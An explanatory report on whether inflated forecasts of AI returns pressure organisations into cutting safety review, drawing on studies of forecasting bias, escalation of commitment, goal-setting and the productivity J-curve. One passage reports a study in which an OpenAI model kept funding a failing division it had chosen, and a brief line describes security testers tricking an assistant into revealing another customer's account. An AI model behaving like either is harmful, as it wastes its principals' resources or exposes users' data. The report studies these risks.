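# How inflated forecasts of AI returns can press organisations to skip safety review

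## Return forecasts, safety reviews and the claimed link between them

Organisations that buy or build an AI system usually decide first whether to fund it and later whether to launch it. Senior managers approve the money based on an estimate of what the system will save or earn. Before launch, specialists check the system for security holes, legal trouble, leaks of personal data and wrong answers. Months can pass between the two decisions, and different people often make them. Some critics argue that the funding decision undermines the launch decision because the estimates are too high and managers build plans on them, so the checks look like an expensive obstacle by the time they start. Others agree that organisations hurry their checks but blame something else, and some doubt that the estimates are too high at all.

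A return forecast is an estimate, made before approval, of the money or time a system will save or earn. Safety review means any check that can delay, change or stop a deployment. This is broader than the word "safety" suggests, and includes a lawyer's review of the vendor's contract, if she can hold up the launch over a clause, and a doctor's trial of a diagnostic tool before a hospital adopts it. A check that cannot affect the deployment does not count, however thorough it is.

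### From idea to launch

Larkfield, an invented broadband company, handles two million customer contacts a year by phone and chat, each costing about $6 in staff time. The head of customer service wants an AI assistant to answer the routine ones, and asks a product manager (who decides what a product should do and gets it built) to write the business case. This document compares forecast benefits with forecast costs to win approval.

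The product manager uses a vendor's brochure and notes from two calls with another company that uses the assistant to estimate that it will resolve 40% of contacts without a person. Forty per cent of two million contacts, at $6 each, is $4.8 million a year. Licences, engineers and upkeep come to $1.2 million a year. The benefit-cost ratio (total benefits divided by total costs) is 4.

On paper, governments ask for more than a ratio. Under the UK government's *Green Book* (2026), a manual for developing, reviewing and approving public spending proposals, officials compare each option with "business as usual" and draw on evaluations of similar earlier projects. They also calculate switching values, the levels that key assumptions would have to reach before the option stopped being worth the money. For Larkfield's assistant the switching value is 10%, because 200,000 contacts at $6 each cover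 the $1.2 million. The assistant could therefore be a sensible purchase even if the 40% forecast is badly wrong. People who argue about AI returns often confuse an inflated forecast with a bad project.

Larkfield's investment committee, chaired by the chief financial officer, approves the business case. Finance then takes $4.8 million out of next year's customer-service budget, and the chief executive tells investors that the assistant will launch in September. The head of customer service gives notice to an outside call centre, whose contract will end the same month. Each of these steps turns the forecast into a commitment, meaning a budget line, target, public promise or launch date. Commitment in this sense involves no error of judgement, since organisations also make commitments based on accurate forecasts. It differs from "escalation of commitment", which *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in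 Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) defines as the tendency to justify further investment by what one has already spent, despite new evidence that the decision may be wrong.

Only after this do the reviews begin in earnest. Engineers connect the assistant to the billing records and run a pilot, a limited trial, on 2% of chats. Larkfield's rules require four reviews before wide use:

- Security engineers try to break the assistant, for instance by typing instructions that trick it into showing another customer's account.
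- A privacy officer checks what personal data the vendor receives, how long it keeps them and whether it trains its models on them.
- Lawyers ask who pays when the assistant offers a refund that the company's terms do not allow.
- A model-testing team runs several thousand old customer questions through it, counts the wrong answers, and looks at whether it fails some customers more often than others.

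*When Tech Leads and Legal Follows*, a piece for company lawyers in Today's General Counsel, lists systems that might trigger legal review automatically: those that process personal data, make automated decisions or deal directly with customers. Larkfield's assistant does all three, so it could hardly have avoided legal review.

Any of the four teams can hold up the launch by refusing to sign, but if the product manager objects, the dispute goes to the chief operating officer, who can order a fix, accept the risk in writing or cancel the project. The chief operating officer also runs customer service and answers for the budget that is $4.8 million short. The same person therefore decides how much review is enough and will have to explain the shortfall if the launch slips past September.

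This arrangement may lack what US bank supervisors call "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines this as critical analysis by people with the expertise to do it, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about change. Larkfield's testers have the expertise, but whether they have the standing depends on the chief operating officer. The guidance is useful here only as a definition. Larkfield is not a bank, and the guidance sets no enforceable standards, mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and excludes generative AI such as this assistant.

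Larkfield's business case and its reviews also go to different people at different times. The US government has tried to combine the two in one document. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, April 2025) told federal agencies to complete an impact assessment before deploying any "high-impact" AI, roughly AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that affect people's rights or safety. The assessment must include the expected savings and comments from a reviewer inside the agency who took no part in development, and the official who accepts the risk must sign. The same memo tells agencies to cut down on "bureaucratic bottlenecks", evidently out of concern that review could be too slow as well as too thin.

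*Manage*, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's playbook on AI risk, advises organisations to weigh a system's risks against its benefits before deciding whether to deploy it. Inflated benefits would tilt that comparison towards launch even if every review were completed in full. This problem is separate from organisations cutting reviews, and shorter queues or stronger reviewers would not fix it.

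Safety review in real organisations is less orderly than at Larkfield. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of practitioners, describes leading firms that have steering committees, cross-functional oversight boards and risk thresholds that a tool must meet before deployment. Others have much less. BSI (2026), the British standards body, cites one survey in which 53% of organisations had a formal approval process for AI and another in which 28% carried out AI impact assessments. Firms also disagree about where review should sit. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), by the privacy professionals' association IAPP and the governance company Credo AI, found no clear best practice for structuring the work, and Credo AI's founder describes the work as often split among privacy, legal, security and risk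 teams. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) describes diffused responsibility and few incentives at the product-manager level. About 80% of the people it surveyed had nonetheless adopted at least one responsible-AI practice, though only 30% had tested for fairness or bias.

Because the rules are so uneven, this report uses "bypass" narrowly, to mean launching without a review that the organisation's own rules require. Larkfield would bypass review if it launched without the privacy officer's signature, but not if its chief operating officer cut model testing from six weeks to two, although the review would be less thorough. A company with no rules on AI cannot bypass review in this sense, even if its launch is reckless.

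Permitted exceptions also differ from bypasses. The federal memo lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement after explaining in writing, based on a risk assessment of the particular system, why meeting it would increase risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the White House budget office within 30 days and recertify it every year. The memo also exempts pilots of limited scale and duration that the same officer has certified. The Federal Reserve accepts that an "urgent business need" may lead a bank to use a model before validation is complete, provided the bank compensates, for example by limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. But a pilot that grows to cover every customer while keeping its exemption is hard to distinguish from a bypass, and a survey limited to bypasses will miss it.

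### Why a forecast can be too high

Suppose that a year after launch, the assistant resolves 25% of contacts. It saves $3 million against a forecast of $4.8 million, so the benefit shortfall (the share of forecast benefits that were not achieved) is 37.5%. Three quite different explanations are consistent with that figure.

The product manager may have been unlucky. Perhaps Larkfield changed its tariffs in the spring and customers rang with harder questions than expected. Chance errors like this fall in both directions, so over many projects they should roughly cancel, and one disappointing project proves nothing about forecasts in general. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), an essay on infrastructure projects, argues that any purely technical explanation must account for forecasts that keep missing in the same direction across times, places and types of project. But a committee that funds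 the two business cases with the highest ratios out of ten will tend to pick those whose errors happened to run upwards, so the funded forecasts can be too high on average even if the ten together were not.

The product manager may instead have believed the 40% without good reason. Optimism bias is an honest tendency to expect better results than the record justifies. She assumed that the help pages were up to date, that customers would take to the chat window and that the vendor's other client was typical, and each assumption was slightly optimistic. The UK government treats the tendency as proven and tells officials to correct for it openly by raising their estimates of cost and duration and lowering their estimates of benefit. Flyvbjerg gives an example from the Apollo programme, where NASA's leadership told its cost engineers that their $10 billion estimate wrongly assumed everything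 would work. The engineers raised it to $13 billion, and the leadership then raised it to $20 billion.

In the remaining story, the product manager saw an early test in which the assistant resolved 25% of contacts, which gives a ratio of 2.5. She knew that the committee had never funded anything below 3, so she wrote 40%. This is strategic misrepresentation, which means deliberately skewing a forecast to win approval. Flyvbjerg quotes a consultant who asked an engineer why cost estimates always came out low. The engineer answered that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

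All three product managers have written the same number. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) counts both optimism bias and strategic misrepresentation as deception, with optimism as self-deception, and notes that both lead to inflated benefit-cost ratios. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) argues that the difference matters mostly for the remedy. An optimist may lower her forecast after seeing the results of twenty similar projects, but someone who inflated the figure on purpose already knew it was too high.

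Whether to expect optimism or strategic misrepresentation depends on the setting. Flyvbjerg long favoured strategic misrepresentation as the explanation for disappointing projects, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman favoured optimism. After years of discussion they agreed that both operate. Optimism explains more when the stakes are low and nobody important is watching, while misrepresentation explains more when a chief executive must have the project, though optimism is still present. Most projects fall between these cases, and Larkfield's probably does too.

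### The claim in four links

The argument that inflated forecasts lead organisations to skip safety review is a chain:

1. Return forecasts for AI systems run too high as a rule.
2. Organisations commit to them.
3. Commitment makes review look costly to the person who decides how much of it to do, because each month of checking seems to throw away a month of the forecast return.
4. That person cuts the review, by shortening it, narrowing it or bypassing it.

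Each link can hold or fail independently of the others. Larkfield's forecast could be far too high without harming review if finance had a policy of leaving budgets untouched until savings showed up in the accounts. Even if the commitments were heavy and the chief operating officer was acutely aware of them, the reviews could still run their full length because the privacy officer reports to the board and will not sign early. Review can also shrink without a forecast, since a team that never wrote a business case may launch without checks because a rival launched last week.

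The link between inflated forecasts and pressure is weaker than it first looks. Commitment to an accurate forecast would also put pressure on the chief operating officer, because delaying an assistant that will save $4.8 million a year is expensive. Inflation adds only the pressure that comes from savings that don't exist, which in Larkfield's case are $1.8 million of the $4.8 million. An inflated forecast and a rushed review at the same company are therefore not enough to support the claim. One would also want to know whether an accurate forecast would have given the reviewers more time.

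People who accept the claimed link think that inflated forecasts drive the pressure on safety review and that more honest forecasts would relieve it. Others think the forecast returns do arrive, but later than predicted, once firms have reorganised their work around the technology. A third group attributes the pressure to competition and slow reviews, and would expect Larkfield to cut corners whatever figure the product manager had forecast.

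## The case that inflated forecasts make review look too expensive

Choosing among honest estimates can make a return forecast too high, even if nobody lies or is optimistic. The argument that inflated forecasts endanger safety review begins with this effect, then turns to the manager who uses the inflated figure to decide how long the review should last.

### Why the winning proposal disappoints

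An investment committee is comparing ten proposals for AI systems, each of which would be worth $5 million to the firm. The analysts are competent and unbiased, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of $2 million, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall within $2 million of the true value. The committee funds the proposal with the highest estimate. On average, the highest of ten such estimates is 1.54 standard deviations, or about $3.1 million, above the true value, so choosing it is enough on its own to make the committee expect about $8.1 million from a system worth $5 million.

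Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that people who choose the option with the highest imperfect estimate should expect disappointment on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. The average overstatement grows with the number of options, from 0.56 standard deviations with two to 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the chosen proposal's overestimate averages at least zero. The committee picks the proposal with the highest estimate, so that estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best proposal, while the chosen proposal's true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best proposal's, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased.

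Ten equally good proposals are the worst case. If three proposals are truly worth $3 million, $5 million and $7 million, and the estimates have the same $2 million error, the committee picks the best one 73% of the time and overstates the winner's value by about $1.1 million on average. Smith and Winkler originally printed an overstatement of 0.22 standard deviations for this case, then corrected it to 0.54 in 2007 after a consultant alerted them to the mistake. The curse therefore shrinks less when proposals differ in value than readers of the original paper would have thought.

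In practice, proposals also share errors. If all ten rely on the same vendor's brochure and the brochure is wrong, their estimates will be too high or too low together. Choosing the highest then adds less error, though the shared error remains.

The problem is worse for AI when its forecasts are more uncertain than those for other projects. Suppose that nine of the ten proposals are routine, say new billing software or a warehouse refit, with a standard error of $1 million, and that the tenth is an AI system with a standard error of $4 million. All ten are still equally good. The AI system now wins about 36% of the time instead of 10%, and when it wins, its forecast is about $4 million too high. A committee with a mixed list of projects will tend to favour the ones with the most uncertain forecasts. Flyvbjerg (2005), in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects*, similarly argues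 that forecast errors in transport vary so widely between projects that they change the ranking. This was a reply to defenders of cost-benefit analysis, who had argued that the best projects still come out on top if all forecasts are wrong by the same margin.

The committee may still be choosing sensibly. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, locates the curse in the estimate of what the decision is worth. It compares this with the winner's curse in bidding, where the lowest bidder for a contract has probably underestimated the costs. An AI buyer makes its error afterwards, when finance enters $8.1 million in its plans. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation of what such projects are worth, which lowers the highest figures the most. Ben-Haim asks where those prior expectations would come from, which is a fair question about a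 technology with a short record.

### What a month of review seems to cost

An overstated forecast does no harm to safety review while it stays in the business case. It matters once someone uses it to work out what a delay would cost. A simple rule is that review pays when

p × d × L > B × t + c

On the left, p is the chance that the system has a serious fault, d is the chance that the review catches it, and L is the loss that catching it avoids. On the right, B is the benefit the system would bring each month, t is the number of months the review delays the launch, and c is the direct cost of the review. Decision-makers count B as the cost of delay for each month the launch waits.

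Pellworth, an invented insurer, has built an AI system to settle household claims. There is a 5% chance that it has a serious fault, such as underpaying every claimant who writes in poor English. A three-month review would catch such a fault 60% of the time, and catching it would save $80 million in back-payments, fines and lost customers. The review is therefore worth $2.4 million. It costs $0.2 million in staff time. The system will actually save $0.3 million a month, so the delay costs another $0.9 million. That makes $1.1 million in total, less than half of what the review is worth. But Pellworth's business case forecasts savings of $1 million a month. On that figure the review appears to cost $3.2 million, more than it is worth, so a conscientious manager who does the sum correctly will cancel it.

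Review starts to look too expensive for Pellworth when the forecast benefit reaches about $0.73 million a month, or 2.4 times the true benefit, which is a large error. Larkfield, the broadband company, forecast $4.8 million a year and got $3 million, a ratio of 1.6. An error of that size would not have led Pellworth to skip its review.

An inflated forecast can shorten a review even when the error is too small to cancel it. Suppose the first month would catch 40% of serious faults, the second another 15% and the third another 5%. Catching those faults is worth $1.6 million, $0.6 million and $0.2 million respectively. At the true benefit, each month of review costs about $0.37 million, so Pellworth should run the first two months and drop the third. At the forecast benefit, each month appears to cost about $1.07 million, so Pellworth stops after one. A forecast 1.8 times the true benefit is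 enough to cut the second month.

The forecast also reverses the decision only if Pellworth carelessly scales up the benefit but not the loss. If the system saves more than three times as much because it settles more than three times as many claims, a hidden fault will also hurt more than three times as many claimants. If Pellworth scaled up the loss by the same factor, the review would be worth $8 million, far more than the $3.2 million it appears to cost. But this mistake is easy to make, because the product manager has to estimate the benefits to win approval, while perhaps nobody has to estimate the harm. Much of the harm also falls on claimants, so a company that counts only its own losses will start from a smaller L.

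The same optimism can lower p, because a manager who expects the system to read nearly every claim correctly will expect few faults as well as large savings. If she puts the chance of a serious fault at 2%, the review is worth only $0.96 million and doesn't pay even if she forecasts the benefit correctly. At 3%, she would cancel the review if her forecast were 1.4 times the true benefit, so an error as large as Larkfield's would be enough. These two effects make the argument harder to test, because a company that skipped review might have overestimated the savings, underestimated the danger or done both, and its business case would record only the savings.

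Doubting the forecast may not help much. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, describe how people anchor on the first number they see and adjust too little from it, even when they know it is wrong. In one study they cite, experienced estate agents read a ten-page booklet about a house before visiting it. The researchers had randomly moved the asking price in the booklet by up to 11% in either direction. This significantly affected the agents' valuations, though the agents insisted that it had not. If a sceptical manager at Pellworth cuts the forecast by 20%, she is left with $0.8 million a month and still cancels the review. The study tested house valuations and did not involve decisions about delay.

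Delay can also really be expensive. When software problems delayed a motorway toll system for lorries that the Toll Collect consortium was building in Germany, the government lost $244 million in revenue a month. Flyvbjerg found that each year of delay on a transport project added 4.64 percentage points to its cost overrun, which for an $8 billion project comes to about $1 million a day.

### Deferred savings and lost savings

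A delay often only postpones savings, but Pellworth's manager assumed that a three-month delay destroys three months of them. If the system will run for 36 months whenever it starts, Pellworth still gets 36 months of savings after a late launch, each three months later than planned. It loses only the interest. At 10% a year, moving a stream of $1 million a month back by three months costs about $0.8 million in today's money. Adding $0.2 million for staff brings the cost of the review to about $1 million, well below its value of $2.4 million. The review is therefore worth doing even if the manager believes the forecast completely, and it would remain worth doing until the forecast was almost ten times the true savings.

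The table gives the cost of the three-month review, including staff, under each combination of assumptions.

| Monthly saving that the manager believes in | If delay postpones the savings | If delay destroys the savings |
|---|---|---|
| $0.3 million (true) | $0.4 million | $1.1 million |
| $1 million (forecast) | $1.0 million | $3.2 million |

Only the bottom right-hand figure is higher than $2.4 million. In this example, the inflated forecast does damage only if someone also counts the postponed savings as lost.

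Budget commitments often lead people to treat delayed savings as lost. Suppose finance has cut $12 million from Pellworth's claims budget for the calendar year because it expects a January launch. If the system starts in April, that year's budget will be $3 million short. The postponed savings will arrive three years later and count towards someone else's budget, so the manager who answers for this year's figures sees the $3 million as lost. Governments make the same kind of commitment. The Australian government, for example, wrote the savings it expected from Robodebt, its automated debt-recovery scheme, into its budget.

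Sometimes the savings are lost for good. A toll operator cannot go back and charge lorries for journeys they made before the system worked. A licence may expire on a fixed date however late the customer starts using it. AI models also go out of date quickly. A company may want to replace a system built around one within a year or two, so three months of review could significantly shorten its useful life. A delay can also cause lasting losses if customers leave for a rival and don't return.

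Commitments can also make delay more harmful. Because Larkfield has given notice to its call centre, a late assistant would force it to hire emergency staff or leave customers waiting on the phone. By then, a chief operating officer who hurries the reviewers may be judging the harm of delay correctly. The earlier mistake was cutting the call centre too far, and the inflated forecast contributed to it. A company that expected the assistant to resolve 25% of contacts instead of 40% would have kept more of its call centre.

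Some people make commitments because they are hard to undo. Work on the Sydney Opera House began in 1959, before the drawings or the funding were complete. Joe Cahill, the premier of New South Wales, feared that his party would lose the coming election and that its opponents would stop the project. According to Bob Carr, a later premier, Cahill told his people to "make such progress that no-one who succeeds me can stop this". In Flyvbjerg and colleagues' account, Cahill kept the budget low to get approval, then started construction early to protect the project. The opera house opened ten years late and 1,400% over budget. Cahill was guarding against political successors rather than safety reviewers, but a launch date announced to investors could commit a company in much the same way.

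Inflated forecasts often do little damage to review until a company makes commitments based on them. If so, companies that are slow to turn forecasts into budgets will probably skip fewer checks, even if their forecasts are just as inflated.

### Defending an earlier decision

Pellworth's manager calculates dispassionately, but from a wrong number. Real managers also have reputations to protect, and the person who approved a system may be reluctant to learn that it was a mistake. The best-known evidence for this comes from an experiment on escalation of commitment that the organisational psychologist Barry Staw published in 1976.

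Staw had about 240 participants play a financial executive at a company with falling earnings. One group chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, should receive $10 million for research and development. The other group read that a different executive had already chosen. All of them then learned how both divisions had done over the next five years, with half told that the chosen division had done well and half that it had done badly. They then divided a further $20 million between the two divisions. Participants gave far more to a failing division if they had chosen it themselves than if another executive had.

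The finding has not held up well. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated the experiment in Polish with 365 participants, about 50% more than Staw had. Participants gave more money to whichever division was doing better, regardless of who had made the first choice. However, Staw had asked the participants who made the first choice to justify it briefly in writing, and Białek and colleagues dropped this step because they thought it might strengthen people's memory of the information. Writing a justification may also make people feel bound by their choice, as writing a business case might for a manager. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which registered its methods in advance, found partial support for Staw, and an entry in FORRT's replication database,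 *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists a further attempt with mixed results.

Escalation may still occur in organisations where the stakes are real. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested Staw's ideas in a working organisation because most of the research had used students. They found conditional support for having one person make the first decision and another make the later one. At Larkfield, that would mean taking the decision about review away from the chief operating officer, who answers for the promised savings.

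Even if Staw was right, his experiment does not closely resemble a decision to skip safety review. His participants had already heard the bad news and had to decide where to put more money, whereas a manager who cuts a review is avoiding news that might be bad. The same wish to be proved right plausibly lies behind both, but Staw did not give participants the option of avoiding the news.

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) also gave Staw's task to o4-mini, an OpenAI language model from April 2025. When the model decided alone, it gave an average of $4.65 million out of $20 million to a failing division that it had chosen itself. In another version, they told the model that it was a finance executive who had championed the division for more than two decades, held stock options that depended on it, and was going through a divorce with a child's college fees to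 pay. It then put 69% of a $50 million budget into the failing division. The model is long out of date, and the prompt combined so many pressures that nobody can tell which of them mattered. Still, companies that let AI agents manage their projects might want to repeat the test.

### When the launch date becomes the target

Commitment usually comes with a target, and hundreds of experiments have found that specific, challenging goals improve performance more than telling people to do their best. In *Goals Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) accept this but argue that managers have ignored the side effects, which include neglecting anything the goal leaves out, taking more risks and cheating.

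Their most relevant example is the Ford Pinto. In the late 1960s Lee Iacocca of Ford set a goal of a car "under 2000 pounds and under $2,000", on sale in 1970. Ordóñez and colleagues write that managers at many levels signed off on safety checks that nobody had carried out, including one on the fuel tank, which could catch fire in a collision. In this report's terms, the managers bypassed review to meet a commitment. But the paper cites no source for the sign-offs. Ford's target also concerned weight, price and date, so the example, if accurate, shows that a hard target can lead managers to skip safety checks without an inflated forecast of returns.

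The experiments are better evidence, although they are about much smaller matters. In one, by Staw and Boettger, students proofread a paragraph for a college brochure that contained grammatical mistakes and glaring errors of content. Those told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than those told to correct only one. In another, by Gilliland and Landis, participants picked stocks under goals for both quantity and quality. When both goals were hard, they sacrificed quality to meet the quantity goal. A launch date is like the quantity goal because anyone can see whether the team met it, whereas a hasty review may end with the same signatures as a thorough one.

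A third experiment, which shares two authors with *Goals Gone Wild*, gave participants the chance to misreport their results. Those with a specific, challenging goal were more likely to do so, especially if they had only just missed it. Companies that often issued quarterly earnings reports tended to meet analysts' expectations and to spend less on research and development. This is a correlation, and companies that report often may differ in other ways. None of these studies included a safety review, and the goals came from experimenters or analysts rather than from a business case.

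Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who had done much of the research on the benefits of goals, replied in *Has goal setting gone wild, or have its attackers abandoned good scholarship?* (2009). *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), a rejoinder by Ordóñez and colleagues, quotes them as objecting that the case against goals consisted of "largely anecdotes" and asking of the cheating experiment, "fair enough, but is this a typical finding?" Ordóñez and colleagues conceded that it was not. They said that most goal-setting studies give participants no opportunity to cheat or take unhealthy risks, so those studies could not have found such effects.

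That reply gives a good explanation for why there is so little evidence of harm, but it doesn't add any evidence, and the dispute doesn't settle how often targets lead people to cut corners. Both sides agree that a narrow goal can draw attention away from whatever it omits. A company could therefore include the review in its target, for example by promising investors a launch "after testing" instead of in September, and keep the benefits of a firm goal.

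### How skipped checks become normal

A manager who shortens one review under pressure may feel uneasy, but by the tenth she may regard the shorter review as the standard. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of drift the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The book is about the US space shuttle that broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, when rubber seals in a booster rocket joint failed, killing its crew of seven.

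Vaughan worked from interviews and the documents that official investigators had collected. NASA and its contractor had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights. Each time, engineers analysed it and judged that enough margin remained, and the shuttle came home safely, so they came to expect the damage. Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, contrary to the familiar explanation that they knowingly broke them to keep to the launch schedule. Vaughan also concluded that pressure over schedules and costs had shaped what they regarded as an acceptable risk long before the night of the final decision.

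Vaughan's history of NASA only partly supports the argument about forecasts. It describes how pressure can weaken review without anyone deciding to weaken it, which suggests that a count of skipped reviews will miss much of the damage. But NASA did hold its reviews, and the standard that engineers applied in them changed. It is also a single case, which Vaughan chose because it ended in disaster. Other programmes may have drifted in the same way without an accident, or faced the same pressure without drifting, and we can't learn from one history how common either is.

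The drift is hard to notice from inside the company. Suppose that Pellworth launches ten AI systems without review, each with a 5% chance of a serious fault. The chance that none of the ten has one is about 60%. After ten clean launches, many managers would conclude that the risk is well below 5% and that reviews are a waste of money, although this result is more likely than not even if the risk is exactly 5%. Each unreviewed success then makes the next review harder to justify. An inflated forecast could start this process by making the first review look too expensive, and the habit of skipping reviews could continue after the company had corrected the forecast.

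Flyvbjerg comes closer than anyone to tying misleading project figures directly to a lost safety measure. Writing about another shuttle, Columbia, whose seven astronauts died in 2003, he connects "the cooking of budgets" to make the underperforming shuttle look good on paper with "shortchanged safety upgrades" related to their deaths. But this is a one-sentence aside in a paper about infrastructure. It relies on an earlier article of his own and doesn't explain how the budgeting led to the shortchanged upgrades.

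## The case that forecasts are early rather than wrong

Larkfield's assistant saved $3 million in its first year against a forecast of $4.8 million. Some economists would advise the company to wait, because they think a new technology brings little return until a company has retrained its staff and rearranged its work, which can take years. Until then, the accounts show the cost of these changes and hardly any of the benefit. The product manager may have forecast the right savings but expected them too soon.

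### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson turned this idea into a model in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). The model covers general purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which spread through most of the economy, keep improving and lead to further inventions. They expected AI to be another. They measure productivity as output divided by the combined input of labour and capital.

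If a company pays ten employees to build an office, accountants record the building as output. If it pays the same ten to redesign its work around AI, they record only the expense, as Syverson (2026) explains in *Understanding AI and Productivity*. Yet the redesign is also an asset that the company will use for years.

Suppose Larkfield's customer-service department has 100 staff, who cost $10 million a year and do work worth $10 million. In the first year, ten of them stop answering customers, rewrite the help pages and train their colleagues to work with the assistant. Two years later, the same 100 people do work worth $11.5 million. From then on, three of them keep the pages up to date. The table leaves out the licence fee.

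| Stage | Recorded output | Recorded productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant | $10.0 million | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rewriting and training | $9.0 million | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Using the new pages | $11.5 million | 1.15 | 1.12 |
| Using and maintaining them | $11.2 million | 1.12 | 1.12 |

In the second row the department seems to have become 10% less productive, because nobody recorded the $1 million of pages and training it produced. In the third row it seems to have gained 15%, but it now relies on an unrecorded input, the pages, whose wear and interest cost perhaps $0.3 million a year. The true gain is about 12% ($11.5 million divided by $10.3 million). In the last row the unrecorded upkeep and the unrecorded input cancel out. On a graph, recorded productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly in a J shape.

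For a whole economy, the error in one year's growth is

true growth − recorded growth = (m − 1) × s × (i − k)

Here m is the value of all the assets, recorded or not, that come with each dollar of recorded spending on the technology. This spending makes up a share s of national output and grows at rate i, while the capital stock grows at rate k. If m is 10, s is 2%, i is 12% and k is 7%, the official figures understate growth by 0.9 percentage points. If spending growth slows until i is below k, they overstate it.

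If unrecorded spending grows at the same pace as the stock of assets it builds, the error disappears. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found this for research and development (R&D) in their 2018 draft. Companies had built up large unrecorded assets alongside their R&D, but had done so steadily for decades, so the official figures were about right. Heavy unrecorded spending therefore isn't enough to produce a J-curve.

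For computer hardware and software, *The Productivity J-Curve* estimated that true productivity in the United States was 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017. Most of the gap came from software. Syverson (2022), in slides with the same title, put the gap at 12.4% for software and 3.7% for hardware in 2016. The paper's 2018 draft had put the software figure at 18.2%.

These estimates depend heavily on m, which nobody can observe directly. An older study found that a dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of stock-market value, with a standard error of $4, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues used $10. They assumed that investors price companies correctly. If investors are too optimistic about technology companies, the estimates include hidden assets that don't exist. That is a real possibility with AI. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) suggests that markets may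 already be pricing in the rising part of the J while the economy is still in the dip.

The model also supports return forecasts less than people often assume. In it, companies keep spending on retraining and redesign until the last dollar brings back just a dollar, after allowing for interest and risk. This means the hidden spending pays for itself, but it is no reason to expect the particular sum that a product manager wrote in a business case. Being early is also a forecasting error. At 10% interest, savings that arrive three years late are worth a quarter less, so a forecast with the right amounts but dates three years too early overstated their value by a third.

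### AI in the productivity figures

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued that the gains from AI had started to arrive. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports his estimate that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade. He said the country was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase", though he wanted several more periods of growth before calling it a trend. He has also publicly bet on productivity growth averaging 1.8% over the 2020s (*AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, geekway newsletter). He has a commercial interest too, having co-founded an AI consulting firm (*Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, The Decoder).

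Newer figures for one part of the economy fit his account. Output per worker in the information sector, which includes publishing, telecoms and data centres, rose 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.17% for the whole economy. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) treats this as a possible early sign of gains from AI. The sector employs only 1.8% of workers, and its productivity had been growing by 7.68% a year since 2010.

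Philip Luck of the think tank CSIS reads the national figures differently in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. He argues that companies kept too many workers through the pandemic and then let headcount drift down, which raises output per hour without any new technology. Output has grown no faster than before the pandemic, whereas it accelerated in the internet boom of the late 1990s. None of Luck's six measures of an industry's exposure to AI predicted which industries sped up by 2024, but the number of surplus workers an industry had kept did predict where hours fell back most.

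Luck's industry data stop in 2024, before most companies had used AI seriously, so they can't exclude later gains. The speed-up began in 2022, when AI spending was still small, and Syverson, who helped devise the J-curve, thinks it is too early to tell where AI is on the curve. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues find that AI has had small effects on national productivity so far but will likely have large ones later.

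In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares the official US budget projections, adopted the hopeful reading by adding an AI productivity gain to its baseline. Luck calculates that federal borrowing could be about $2.2 trillion higher over ten years if the recent speed-up proves temporary. If Brynjolfsson is right about the harvest phase, his model implies that official productivity figures will now start to exaggerate the gains.

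Evidence from individual factories is more useful to a company like Larkfield. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau surveys from 2017 and 2021, before generative AI, to study American manufacturers. At first, plants one standard deviation higher on the paper's AI index were 1.33% less productive, and the estimated loss was about 44% for businesses on the margin of adopting AI. Early adopters that survived went on to grow faster than others.

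This dip was mostly a real loss, unlike the one in the 2021 model. Plants held more half-finished stock and shed workers. Older plants also dropped useful management routines, which accounts for about half of their loss. McElheran and colleagues could not determine when the average plant came out ahead, and their figures for later growth exclude plants that closed. A manager can't tell from the study whether her company will survive.

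### Hirschman's hiding hand

The economist Albert Hirschman went further and argued that a mistaken forecast can do good. His main example, in *The principle of the hiding hand* (1967), is a paper mill in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. The mill opened in 1953 and got about 85% of its raw material from one kind of bamboo in the nearby hills. A few years later that bamboo flowered, which it does once in 50 to 70 years, and died. The dead stems fell apart on their way down the river. The managers imported pulp, organised collection of bamboo from villages across the province, and began testing faster-growing plants. Hirschman thought the mill might end up with a more varied supply than its planners had intended.

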